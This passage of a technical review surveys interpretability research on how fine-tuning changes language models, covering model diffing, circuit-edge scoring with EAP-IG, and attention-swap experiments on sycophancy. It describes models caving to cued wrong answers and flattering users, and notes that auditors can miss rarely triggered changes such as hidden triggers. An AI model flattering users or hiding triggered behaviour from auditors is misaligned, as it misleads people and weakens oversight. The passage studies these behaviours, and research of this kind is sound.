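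The distinction matters for predicting what the model will do on other inputs. Suppose a user states an opinion so forcefully that A rises to 6 while C stays at 2. With the weaker weight, B rises to 0.4. With the new inhibition, B rises to 3.6, more than twice its original value in the base model, and the model flatters the user again. With the inhibition, B also recovers fully on any input where C is inactive. Testing many inputs could therefore distinguish the two explanations, if their predictions differ on some of those inputs.

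Experiments on real models also suggest that similar behaviour can come from different internal structures. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B to answer in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed. One version of each model received ordinary format instructions, and the other received made-up codes that the base model had never seen. The source problems, target answers and training set-up were otherwise the same, and every version used the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time on new problems.

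The versions trained on codes relied more on interaction between early and late layers. Zhou measured this by taking the new late layers' effect on the tuned model's earlier state and subtracting their effect on the base model's. The result was 5.56 logits higher for the codes than for the ordinary instructions in Qwen and 4.18 higher in Llama, and the gap was positive for all three training seeds of each model. Models trained to give the same answers can therefore split the work between layers differently. But the prompts differed, and a model has to learn a new code somewhere, so the experiment doesn't show two mechanisms for the same task. Barez and colleagues cite pretraining work that comes closer to showing this, in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm persisted.

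Finding a feature doesn't show how a model uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing previous faults that a dictionary finds only in the tuned model. Finding it doesn't prove that it influences what the tuned model does. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise leave open whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in representation. Methods that model the changed computation have the opposite limitation. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), their features indicate which inputs trigger new computation but not whether the underlying representations are new.

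### Changes that stay dormant on the comparison text

The argument that later layers would reveal the change assumes that the comparison includes text on which the two models behave differently. If nobody in the comparison text states an opinion, A stays at zero and the weaker connection has no effect on activations at any layer. The problem is worst for rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one document out of a million, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it.

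A comparison can miss a change even on text that activates A. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight from 0.02 to 0.1 instead of lowering it. When A is 2, B's input is at or below zero in both models, so B is 0 in both. When A is 5, B is still 0 in the base model but 0.3 in the tuned one. The comparison would find the change only if its text included unusually strong opinions.

A comparison on plain web text would also miss much of what chat-tuning changed, because such text lacks template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these tokens. They then ran the chat model's later layers on the chat model's activations for template tokens and the base model's activations for all other tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close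 to the chat model's as those produced by adding the more chat-specific half of the features they had tested.

Fine-tuning often changes how a model processes text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports traces of this kind and attributes them to a concept shared by all the training samples. Removing the resulting bias from the activations made the tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Such a trace can reveal that someone trained a model on false facts about baking, but not which connections changed.

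An auditor also can't count on finding a trace. The trace became weaker when the training samples did not all share one concept. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it, but sometimes also made the model learn the intended lesson less well.

Auditors can also choose text that is more likely to bring out a difference. Kassem and colleagues use the models' own answers, which will contain any habit that shows in everyday conversation but not a behaviour that needs a specific trigger. Dumas and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight differences without using activations. Those differences exist whether or not any text brings them out, but the weights alone don't show on which inputs, if any, a changed connection has an effect.

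## Does fine-tuning change connections more than components?

The blind spots of feature-level diffs matter little if fine-tuning rarely changes a connection without also changing the components it joins. Most of the evidence comes from circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, not dictionary features. A head can carry many features, so it can count as the same node before and after fine-tuning while writing quite different things to the residual stream. A changed edge between a head and an MLP may therefore come from a new feature passing along it rather than from a change in how features present in both models connect.

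### Scoring an edge

In a circuit of attention heads and MLPs, an edge from component A to a later component B represents the part of B's input that comes from A. A researcher can test the edge with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt "12 + 7 =" and a corrupted prompt "12 − 7 =". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces A's contribution to B's input with its contribution from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output a lot, the edge matters for the task.

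Testing edges one at a time is slow, because a model with 400 heads and MLPs has nearly 80,000 edges from an earlier component to a later one. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all these edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the message from the earlier component to the later one by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that message.

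The gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the loss grows as the square of the message, from 0 at the clean value of 0 to 1 at the corrupted value of 1. The gradient at the clean value is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 although the true effect is 1. Losses that measure how far the output has moved from the clean output have this problem, since they are at their minimum when nothing has moved. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids it by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted run:

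edge score = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (∇₁L + ∇₂L + … + ∇ₘL) / m |

Here e_clean and e_corr are A's messages on the two prompts, ∇ₖL is the gradient of the loss at the k-th point, and m is the number of points. In the example, five evenly spaced points ending at the corrupted value give gradients of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Their average gives a score of 1.2, much closer to the true effect. The highest-scoring edges and the components they join form the circuit.

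The gradient also depends on everything after B, so an edge's score can change even when A and B don't. If A's message changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score is 0.6. If fine-tuning makes a later layer half as sensitive to B's output, the gradient falls to 0.15 and the score to 0.3. The edge may then drop out of the circuit, even though A still writes the same message and B reads it with the same weights.

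### Five arithmetic tasks

The claim that fine-tuning mainly changes edges comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They argue that earlier studies mostly chose tasks that the base model could already do, where fine-tuning has little to add. They therefore picked five kinds of problem that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 24 layers, does badly:

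- addition and subtraction
- multiplication and division
- continuing a number sequence
- finding a least common multiple
- evaluating a linear function

LoRA fine-tuning trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. It raised the model's accuracy from 18.3 per cent to about 80 per cent on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 32 to nearly 99 per cent on linear functions.

Wang and colleagues used 80 per cent of each data set for training and the rest for extracting circuits, once before training and at ten checkpoints during it. They ran EAP-IG with five points and kept the top 5 per cent of edges. To check that such a circuit C accounts for the behaviour of the full model M, they calculated its faithfulness, where F is a measure of performance:

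faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

At every checkpoint, faithfulness was above 70 per cent for all tasks and above 80 per cent for most. But the base model gets most sums wrong, so a faithful circuit reproduces its errors, and the model may not have a stable mechanism to find. To test this, Wang and colleagues altered between 10 and 90 per cent of the prompts and extracted the circuits again. The base model's edges stayed far more consistent than those of a randomly initialised model, which suggests that the circuits reflect something the base model had learned.

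They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit from each checkpoint to the next:

change rate = average over checkpoints of (number changed since the last checkpoint / number in the initial circuit) × 100%

In the tasks on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, the change rate of edges was two to three times that of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other tasks, under two alternatives to LoRA, and under full fine-tuning. The same was true for addition and subtraction in two other models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The changes became smaller as training went on. They were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

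The rate adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same as the first. The 5 per cent quota also adds to the turnover, because an edge with a constant score can lose its place when another edge's score rises.

Wang and colleagues also used the edge changes to improve training. They gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and fewer to the rest. Accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose the five layers at random and 78.4 per cent for ordinary LoRA with slightly more parameters. The layers whose edges change most therefore seem to matter for learning the task. For most tasks, though, the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate than ordinary LoRA, which may explain part of the gain over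 it. Wang and colleagues didn't try choosing layers by their node changes, so the experiment doesn't show that edges are a better guide than nodes.

### How much of the gap is counting?

EAP-IG scores edges, so a node presumably stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. This makes nodes much harder to lose than edges. Suppose that each edge has a 30 per cent chance of dropping out, independently of the others. The chance that a node loses all its edges depends on how many it has:

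| Edges the node has | Chance that the node drops out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0006%, or about 6 in a million |

If half of the nodes have one edge, half have ten, and 30 per cent of the edges are removed independently at random, about 15 per cent of the nodes lose all their edges and disappear. Edges then change at twice the rate of nodes, even though the example doesn't assume that fine-tuning preserves components. Real edges aren't independent, since a head that becomes inactive loses all its outgoing edges together, and this brings the two rates closer.

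The ratio of edge changes to node changes can be about two even when fine-tuning changes only components. If fine-tuning removes 5 per cent of the nodes and leaves the connections between the remaining nodes unchanged, an edge survives only if both of its nodes survive. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so nearly 10 per cent of the edges disappear. This assumes that the removed nodes have as many edges as the average node. Nodes that are barely in the circuit probably have fewer, which would lower the ratio.

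The ratio of two to three is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning acts on connections rather than components. A better test would remove and add the same number of edges at random and count how many nodes change. If fine-tuning changed fewer nodes than these random edits did, components would be more stable than the edge changes imply. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline.

The edge changes are real even if the counting argument is right. Most nodes remained while many edges between them changed, and an auditor who compared only lists of important heads and MLPs would miss much of this. But the counting argument removes the reason to treat the gap between the two rates as a discovery about how fine-tuning works.

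### Earlier evidence for reuse

Studies from 2024 mostly described fine-tuning as building on what the base model already had. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things a text mentions and what it says about them. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are considerably better at this than their base model. Prakash and colleagues found that largely the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning, and in the same way, by tracking the position of the correct entity. When they ran the base model's circuit with the tuned models' weights, it outperformed the entire base model. They attributed most of the gain to better handling of positional information.

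Like Wang and colleagues, this study found that most components remain, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. The studies also used different tasks and training data. A model that can already track entities has a circuit that fine-tuning can improve, but a model that gets four out of five sums wrong may have to form one. The entity-tracking result is also compatible with changes at a finer level. The same heads could handle position better because their inputs carry a clearer signal, or because they read the old signal more strongly.

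Two other studies from that year are consistent with this, as summarised in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning on artificial, precisely defined tasks as adding a thin wrapper around existing capabilities. Lee and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. They found that DPO makes a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxic text, without removing them.

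The toxicity result is the closest of these three to rewiring between features, because it concerns directions in the activations rather than whole heads.

### Overlap between base and tuned models

Newer studies compare the two models' circuits in different ways, and their results partly conflict. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) examined anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They turned 100 questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they put a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and contained a low or high number. For comparison, they replaced the number with a row of Xs. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

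The nodes are again heads and MLPs, and Owusu and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG. For each question, they measured the logit of the correct answer minus that of the answer that matches the anchor. Circuits of edges recovered the anchor's effect on this difference much better than circuits of nodes did, with an average recovery across circuit sizes of 0.92 to 0.97 for edges and 0.60 to 0.71 for nodes. Edges therefore describe the behaviour more precisely, but this does not by itself mean that fine-tuning changes them more.

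A base model and its tuned version shared 64 to 66 per cent of their top 5 per cent of edges. Two random selections of that size would share about 5 per cent. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71 per cent. Instruction tuning therefore changed the set of top edges only slightly more than changing the number in the prompt did.

To see whether the differing edges matter, Owusu and colleagues tested each circuit outside the setting where they found it. They kept the circuit's activations from the prompt without a number and took all other activations from the prompt with a number. A score of 1 means the circuit restores the whole difference between the two prompts, and a score above 1 means it overshoots. Random sets of edges scored about 0.

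| Model and anchor tested | Its own circuit | Same model, circuit for the other anchor | Same anchor, circuit from the model's other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
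| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

For low anchors, the circuit from the model's other version always scored further from 1 than the circuit for the other anchor. In the Qwen base model it restored only 29 per cent of the difference, although it shared about two thirds of its edges with the circuit that restored 92 per cent. For high anchors, the circuit from the other version did better in two of the four cases. These uneven scores suggest that instruction tuning changed which edges matter for some prompts, but they also show that small circuits can be erratic. For example, Llama's tuned version did better with the circuit for high anchors than with its own circuit for low ones. Most of these differences disappear with larger circuits.

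### Do the components stay?

The strongest evidence for stable components covers only attention heads. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it has memorised, for example by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it further with nine recipes based on supervised tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. On questions like those in its training data, the DPO version followed the prompt in 96 per cent of the clear-cut cases, up from 59 per cent.

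To find the heads responsible, Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn, then did the same for six of the trained versions. Each trained version shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.2 heads on average. None of the starting model's top eight was also in the top eight for recalling facts from memory, so the overlap isn't due to a few heads that matter for everything.

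The representation was stable too. Gupta and Gupta computed a direction by taking the starting model's average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracting the average when it followed its memory. The corresponding directions in four trained versions had cosine similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 with this one. Adding the direction to the starting model's activations produced 35 per cent of the gain from DPO without noticeable side effects.

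So the behaviour changed a great deal while the most important heads and this direction stayed much the same. Stronger connections into or out of the heads would explain this, but so would a stronger signal along the same connections. Gupta and Gupta did not measure the connections. They also note that studying one set of heads and one direction cannot rule out new computation elsewhere in the model. Swapping attention patterns between the two versions would test one of these possibilities more directly.

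In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much less stable components. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and extracted circuits throughout training. Other components replaced many of the important ones, even on a task about gender where the model was already more than 85 per cent accurate. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of attention heads in reasoning models, also describes specialised groups of heads that emerge during post-training.

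Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a component. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' circuits, each node is a single weight matrix, such as the query or output matrix of attention. If fine-tuning changes where a head attends but not what it copies, a comparison of whole heads shows the same node before and after. A comparison of matrices may show that the query matrix has become important and the value matrix less so.

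Their main measure, circuit distance, avoids the all-or-nothing counting of edges. It adds up how much each edge's effect on the output has changed:

circuit distance = Σ |I′(A → B) − I(A → B)|

Here I and I′ are the effects of patching the edge from A to B before and after training. The distance was consistently larger for attention than for MLPs. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning easily changes attention circuits but leaves MLP circuits largely unchanged.

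This gap may also be partly due to the number of edges, since the sum grows with each edge and attention has far more of them. In Owusu and colleagues' graphs, about 95 per cent of all possible edges run from one attention head to another. Chen, Chen and colleagues scale the distance by the range of the effects, which does not correct for the number of edges.

Measurement noise may also contribute to these differences. When Chen, Chen and colleagues extracted circuits from two random fifths of the same data, the rankings of attention edges agreed less than those of MLP edges. They interpret low agreement to mean that the model has not yet settled on a mechanism. But if two data samples give different attention edges in the same model, some of the apparent change between checkpoints could also come from sampling.

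### Differences that appear without a new mechanism

A second fine-tuning run with a different random seed also ends in a different model. To find out how different, Chen, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe and compared the results with one another as well as with the base model. Unlike the circuits above, their graph does have dictionary features as nodes. Its edges link features in layer 14 to features in layer 22 that are strongly active on the same text, so they record co-occurrence and not the influence of one feature on another. (Graphs that estimate such influence have instabilities of their own.)

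They kept the 10,000 strongest edges and measured the Jaccard distance, the share of edges in either graph that are not in both. After 29 steps of supervised tuning, the distance from the base model was between 0.057 and 0.062. Two runs that differed only in their seed were between 0.034 and 0.038 apart, more than half the distance from the base model. After the same number of DPO steps, the distance from the base model was 0.032 to 0.036 and the distance between runs was 0.030 to 0.033, so the two ranges overlap. A light form of reinforcement learning moved the graph no further from the base model than its runs were from each other.

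The change from supervised tuning therefore exceeds the variation between seeds, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B. A rough calculation estimates how much of this change the runs share. Suppose each run changes some edges that every run changes and some that only it changes. The distance between two runs then includes both runs' own changes, while a run's distance from the base model includes its own changes and the shared ones. The typical distance is 0.036 between runs and 0.059 from the base model, so each run's own changes account for about 0.018, or 30 per cent of its distance from the base model. For DPO, they account for about half. A change no larger than the variation between seeds can therefore still include a part that every run shares, and Chen, Le and colleagues treat such results as a failure to detect a change rather than proof that there is none.

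A few reruns also can't give strong statistical evidence. If fine-tuning had no systematic effect, the base model would be like one more run. With four fine-tuning runs, the chance that the base model is the odd one out of the five could then be as high as one in five, however large the gap. Building the same graph on a different type of graphics processor also changed it by about as much as changing the seed did.

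Wang and colleagues averaged accuracies over several seeds but did not compare circuits between them, so we don't know how much of their edge turnover a second run would reproduce. By the counting argument, random variation between runs should also affect more edges than nodes. The two- to threefold ratio of edge change to node change would be stronger evidence if it were clearly higher than the ratio between two runs of the same recipe.

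Extracting a circuit adds variation even when the model stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted each circuit three times with ACDC, which removes the edges with the smallest measured effect on the output. The nodes were attention heads and MLPs.

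The models seem to copy rare and common tokens in the same way, even though the 75 circuits differed from band to band. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. Repeated extractions within a single band also produced different circuits that computed the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that several routes through the model carry the same information, and that small details of the input determine which ones the method selects. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same tests detected two mechanisms in those models, so they can detect real differences.

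Fine-tuning with LoRA or on all weights makes small changes in many places, and these could affect which edges are selected as easily as a change of vocabulary could. Two edge sets that differ after fine-tuning may therefore belong to one mechanism with several interchangeable routes. EAP-IG selects edges differently from ACDC, so its edge sets may vary by a different amount.

A transfer test can help separate the two cases by running the base model's edges in the tuned model and vice versa. Prakash and colleagues found that a circuit transferred well from base to tuned models, and Owusu and colleagues found mixed results. Wang and colleagues do not report this test for their arithmetic circuits. The test has to keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, and in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments this raised a circuit's apparent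 accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With those extra connections, a base model's circuit could seem to work in the tuned model even if fine-tuning had changed which connections matter.

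## Can fine-tuning redirect attention while the features stay?

Edge scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning has changed which tokens attention heads attend to. A more direct test is to replace one model's attention patterns with another's, leave the rest of its computation alone, and see whether its behaviour moves towards the other model's. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) appear to be the first to have done this for successive stages of fine-tuning, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

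### Cues, caving and the heads involved

The behaviour under study is a simple form of sycophancy. A model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option but gives no real evidence for it. The cue may be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that shows the same question with a wrong answer. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued option with it. The caving rate is normally the number of questions on which the model caves divided by the number it gets right without the cue. In the experiments below on copied weights, short tuning runs and added directions, the rate instead counts every choice of the cued option in a fixed set of questions.

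Caving misses smaller shifts, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin also measured susceptibility:

susceptibility = p(cued option | cue) − p(cued option | no cue)

If a cue raises the probability of option B from 0.10 to 0.35 and the model still answers A, it hasn't caved, but its susceptibility is 0.25.

To find the heads responsible, they took questions on which a model caves and replaced one head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked heads by how often this restored the correct answer, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together on further cases. This reversed 92 per cent of the caving in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. For Llama, they had also used a fifth of the test cases to select the heads.

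Different kinds of cue mostly act through these same heads. In the two models that Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested, heads selected without using one kind of cue still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the caving that cue caused. But the top eight heads in Qwen-2.5-14B reversed only 44 per cent of caving, and on open-ended questions the circuit heads reversed only 16 per cent in Gemma-2-2b and 7 per cent in Llama.

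Gupta, Zhang and Jin call a head a reader if its strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the cued option. They call a head a writer if replacing it reverses much of the caving even though it attends mostly to other tokens. There is only weak evidence for the relay from readers to writers that these names suggest. In Gemma-2-2b, the only model where they tested it, replacing three readers reversed 17 of 76 cases, but only 1 when they held the writers' outputs fixed. Replacing three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 cases, and 3 with the writers' outputs fixed, so the writers pass on signals from other heads too. A reader may also attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it.

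### Old heads in a new format

If fine-tuning had built caving into these heads, restoring their original weights should remove it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into a tuned model. In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, caving was 0.80 before the copy and 0.81 to 0.82 after it. In Gemma-2-2b, it fell from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99. Copying the key and value weights in Tulu had as little effect.

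In a positive control, copying layers 0 to 11 of the tuned Tulu model into the base model raised caving from 0.21 to 0.90 and accuracy without a cue from 0.03 to 0.72. The six readers and writers all lie in layers 15 to 20, so they still had their base weights. They evidently work much as they do in the tuned model once the early layers supply different input.

Most base models also cave when the question is in plain text. On matched plain-text questions, the Llama base model caved on 75 per cent and Meta's instruction-tuned version on 58 per cent. In chat format, the figures were 0 and 48 per cent. Base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so that comparison uses only a few questions and is weak evidence of whether they would cave.

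Very little training makes a base model cave in chat format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. Caving reached 0.86 to 0.94 across three samples of training examples, compared with 0.80 for the Tulu model, which was tuned on 939,000 examples. Replacing the outputs of the eight heads that ranked highest in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new caving. Training on examples of computer code produced nearly as much caving. However, the briefly tuned models were less capable, answering about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73 per cent for the Tulu model.

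Adding eight generic dialogue turns before the question produced part of this effect, raising the base model's caving from 0.22 to 0.69. The dialogue doesn't change the weights, so changed weights can't explain this rise. In a separate test, the same texts without chat roles did not change susceptibility.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports another way for neutral data to cause sycophancy. When two teacher models wrote the neutral answer pairs for preference training, the student model's rate of sycophantic agreement closely followed the log-ratio of the teachers' rates. This result describes the student's behaviour but does not show what changes inside the model.

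### Swapping attention between training stages

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are open model families whose developers released checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from several stages of training. In both families, training ends with reinforcement learning (RL), after DPO. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared susceptibility before and after RL in 13 tests across five models and several sets of cues. Susceptibility rose in 12 tests, by 0.009 to 0.116, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where RL changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model. Confidence on the questions without cues did not reliably change, so the models had not simply become less sure of their answers.

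To find out whether attention explains the rise, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the DPO and RL checkpoints on the same prompts and recorded their attention patterns. They then reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in a middle band, the six layers just below the lowest reader. These are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. The swap covered all heads and positions in the band, and everything else came from the checkpoint's own weights. The result is the fraction of the difference in susceptibility S that the swap moves:

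M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

Suppose S is 0.30 after DPO and 0.38 after RL. If replacing the DPO checkpoint's attention patterns with the RL checkpoint's raises S to 0.356, then M is 0.056 / 0.08 = 0.7.

For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo. The models still answered the questions without cues correctly, so the swap had done no obvious damage. These figures come from only 57 and 54 questions, and the difference they explain is small. RL raised susceptibility by about 0.075 in both models on a larger set of questions with cues of varying strength.

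### Controls and missed rules

Replacing patterns in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin also swapped patterns in random sets of layers. They had decided in advance that swapping the middle band must move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set without middle-band or reader layers. Tulu failed this test. Two random sets happened to include layer 17, which holds the main writer, and swapping them moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference.

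A second round of controls excluded that layer as well. In each model family, 20 new random sets all gave values between −0.3 and 0.3 in both directions, which the researchers count as no transfer. Swapping Tulu's layer 17 alone gave values of 0.68 and 0.64, and adding it to the middle band raised M to 0.88 and 0.89. The second round therefore supports a specific role for these middle layers, but the researchers first noticed that layer 17 mattered on the same questions they then used to confirm it.

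Another experiment multiplied attention to the cue by a constant factor, chosen so that the reader heads' attention matched the other checkpoint's. Applying this factor in the middle band closed 0.75 to 0.99 of the difference between the checkpoints. Applying it only at the reader heads closed none of the difference in Tulu and less than half in OLMo, so the strength of caving doesn't depend only on how much the reader heads attend to the cued letter.

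Thirteen of the rules that Gupta, Zhang and Jin set in advance were not met. The table lists the nine that concern attention. The other four concern very strong cues, reasoning before answering, retraction after a user's challenge, and commercial models. The researchers kept the rules in their own project log, which has no external timestamps.

| Test | Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
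| Pattern swap, first controls | Middle band moves more than twice as much as the strongest control | In Tulu, controls with the writer layer moved 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Pattern swap on two further kinds of cue, first run | Both random sets in each test stay below 0.3 | One set in Tulu reached 0.47 |
| Swap of value vectors | Below 0.3 | 0.38 and 0.33 in Tulu |
| Constant shift of the queries | At least 0.3 | 0.23 and 0.24 in OLMo |
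| Scaling attention in all layers | At least 0.6 in all four cases | 0.51 in one Tulu case |
| Scaling attention in one set of layers | At least 0.6 of the effect of scaling all layers, and clearly above controls | 0.54 in one OLMo case |
| Scaling attention at the readers | At least 0.6, with random heads below half the readers' effect | About 0.36 in OLMo, none in Tulu |
| Scaling the middle band in base models | Susceptibility rises at every step, and more than in other bands | Fell from 0.34 to 0.32 at the last step in OLMo |
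| Readers' attention on the four original kinds of cue | Rises clearly from DPO to RL (t above 2) | t = 1.1 in Tulu |

Some of these failures are narrow, and the pattern swap on new kinds of cue still moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference wherever it was measurable. The failures at the reader heads matter more, because they contradict a simple account in which RL makes a few heads attend more strongly to the cue.

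Further swaps separated the parts of attention. Queries and keys together determine the attention pattern, so swapping both has exactly the same effect as swapping the pattern. The table gives M for each part swapped on its own, in both directions.

| Part that comes from the other checkpoint | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern (queries and keys) | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
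| Queries only | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.57 and 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The shares don't have to add up to 1, because the parts interact. In OLMo, most of the change is in what the heads look for. In Tulu, the change is more evenly spread, and the content the heads copy has also changed.

### New weights or new inputs?

The swap is good evidence that a change in routing carries most of the rise in susceptibility. But a head can attend to a different token for two reasons. Its query is q = W_Q h, where h is the residual stream after normalisation. With a prime for the later checkpoint, the difference between the two queries is

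q′ − q = (W_Q′ − W_Q)h′ + W_Q(h′ − h)

The first term comes from changed weights, which is rewiring as defined here, and the second comes from the old weights applied to a changed input. In one dimension, a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 give a query of 1. The query rises to 1.5 if either the weight becomes 0.75 or the input becomes 3. Swapping the query transfers 1.5 in either case.

The weight copies, the eight dialogue turns and an experiment with a single direction are all evidence for changed inputs. In that experiment, Gupta, Zhang and Jin used prompts without cues and subtracted the base model's average layer-12 activation at the last token from the tuned Tulu model's. Adding this vector to the base model raised its caving from 0.18 to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the tuned model. A random vector had no effect. However, with the vector added, the base model answered only 40 per cent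 of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79 per cent for the tuned model.

All of this evidence concerns the step from a base model to a chat model, but the attention swaps concern the later step from DPO to RL, which could work differently. Putting the RL checkpoint's query and key weights into the middle band of the DPO checkpoint would help separate the two terms, but the study reports no such test. The closest test is the constant shift in the table of missed rules, which adds the average difference between the checkpoints' queries, one vector per layer. This reproduced the whole query effect in Tulu and less than half of it in OLMo, but a constant shift could come from either term.

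Changing the input can redirect attention without changing the weights. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same model behaves on prompts with and without a persuasive but false passage. In Llama-3, a single head in layer 17 largely determines which option the model chooses. Restoring only this head's attention pattern to that from the prompt without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, and restoring its whole output raised it by 47. Earlier heads read the persuasive keywords and mark the option that the layer-17 head then copies. The layer-17 head has the same position as the main writer that Gupta, Zhang and Jin found in Llama-3.1.

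Sun and colleagues also showed that changing weights is enough to redirect attention. They froze each model and trained only a small correction to the keys of such heads, which applied only when the last token of the prompt attended to the other tokens. On factual questions, accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models, and about 95 per cent of the correct answers to prompts without persuasion stayed the same. The training leaves the first corrected head's inputs unchanged, so a dictionary at any earlier layer would show no difference. This is a clear case of redirected attention with unchanged features, but the researchers designed the training to change nothing else, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model.

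### The same heads with a stronger effect

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) helps locate the change between a base and a tuned model. It separates attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion from heads that retrieve an answer. The method compares prompts that include a wrong opinion with prompts in which two options have swapped letters. Both changes alter the letter the model chooses, but only the first involves an opinion. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion starts to affect the last token around layer 12, and the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 on.

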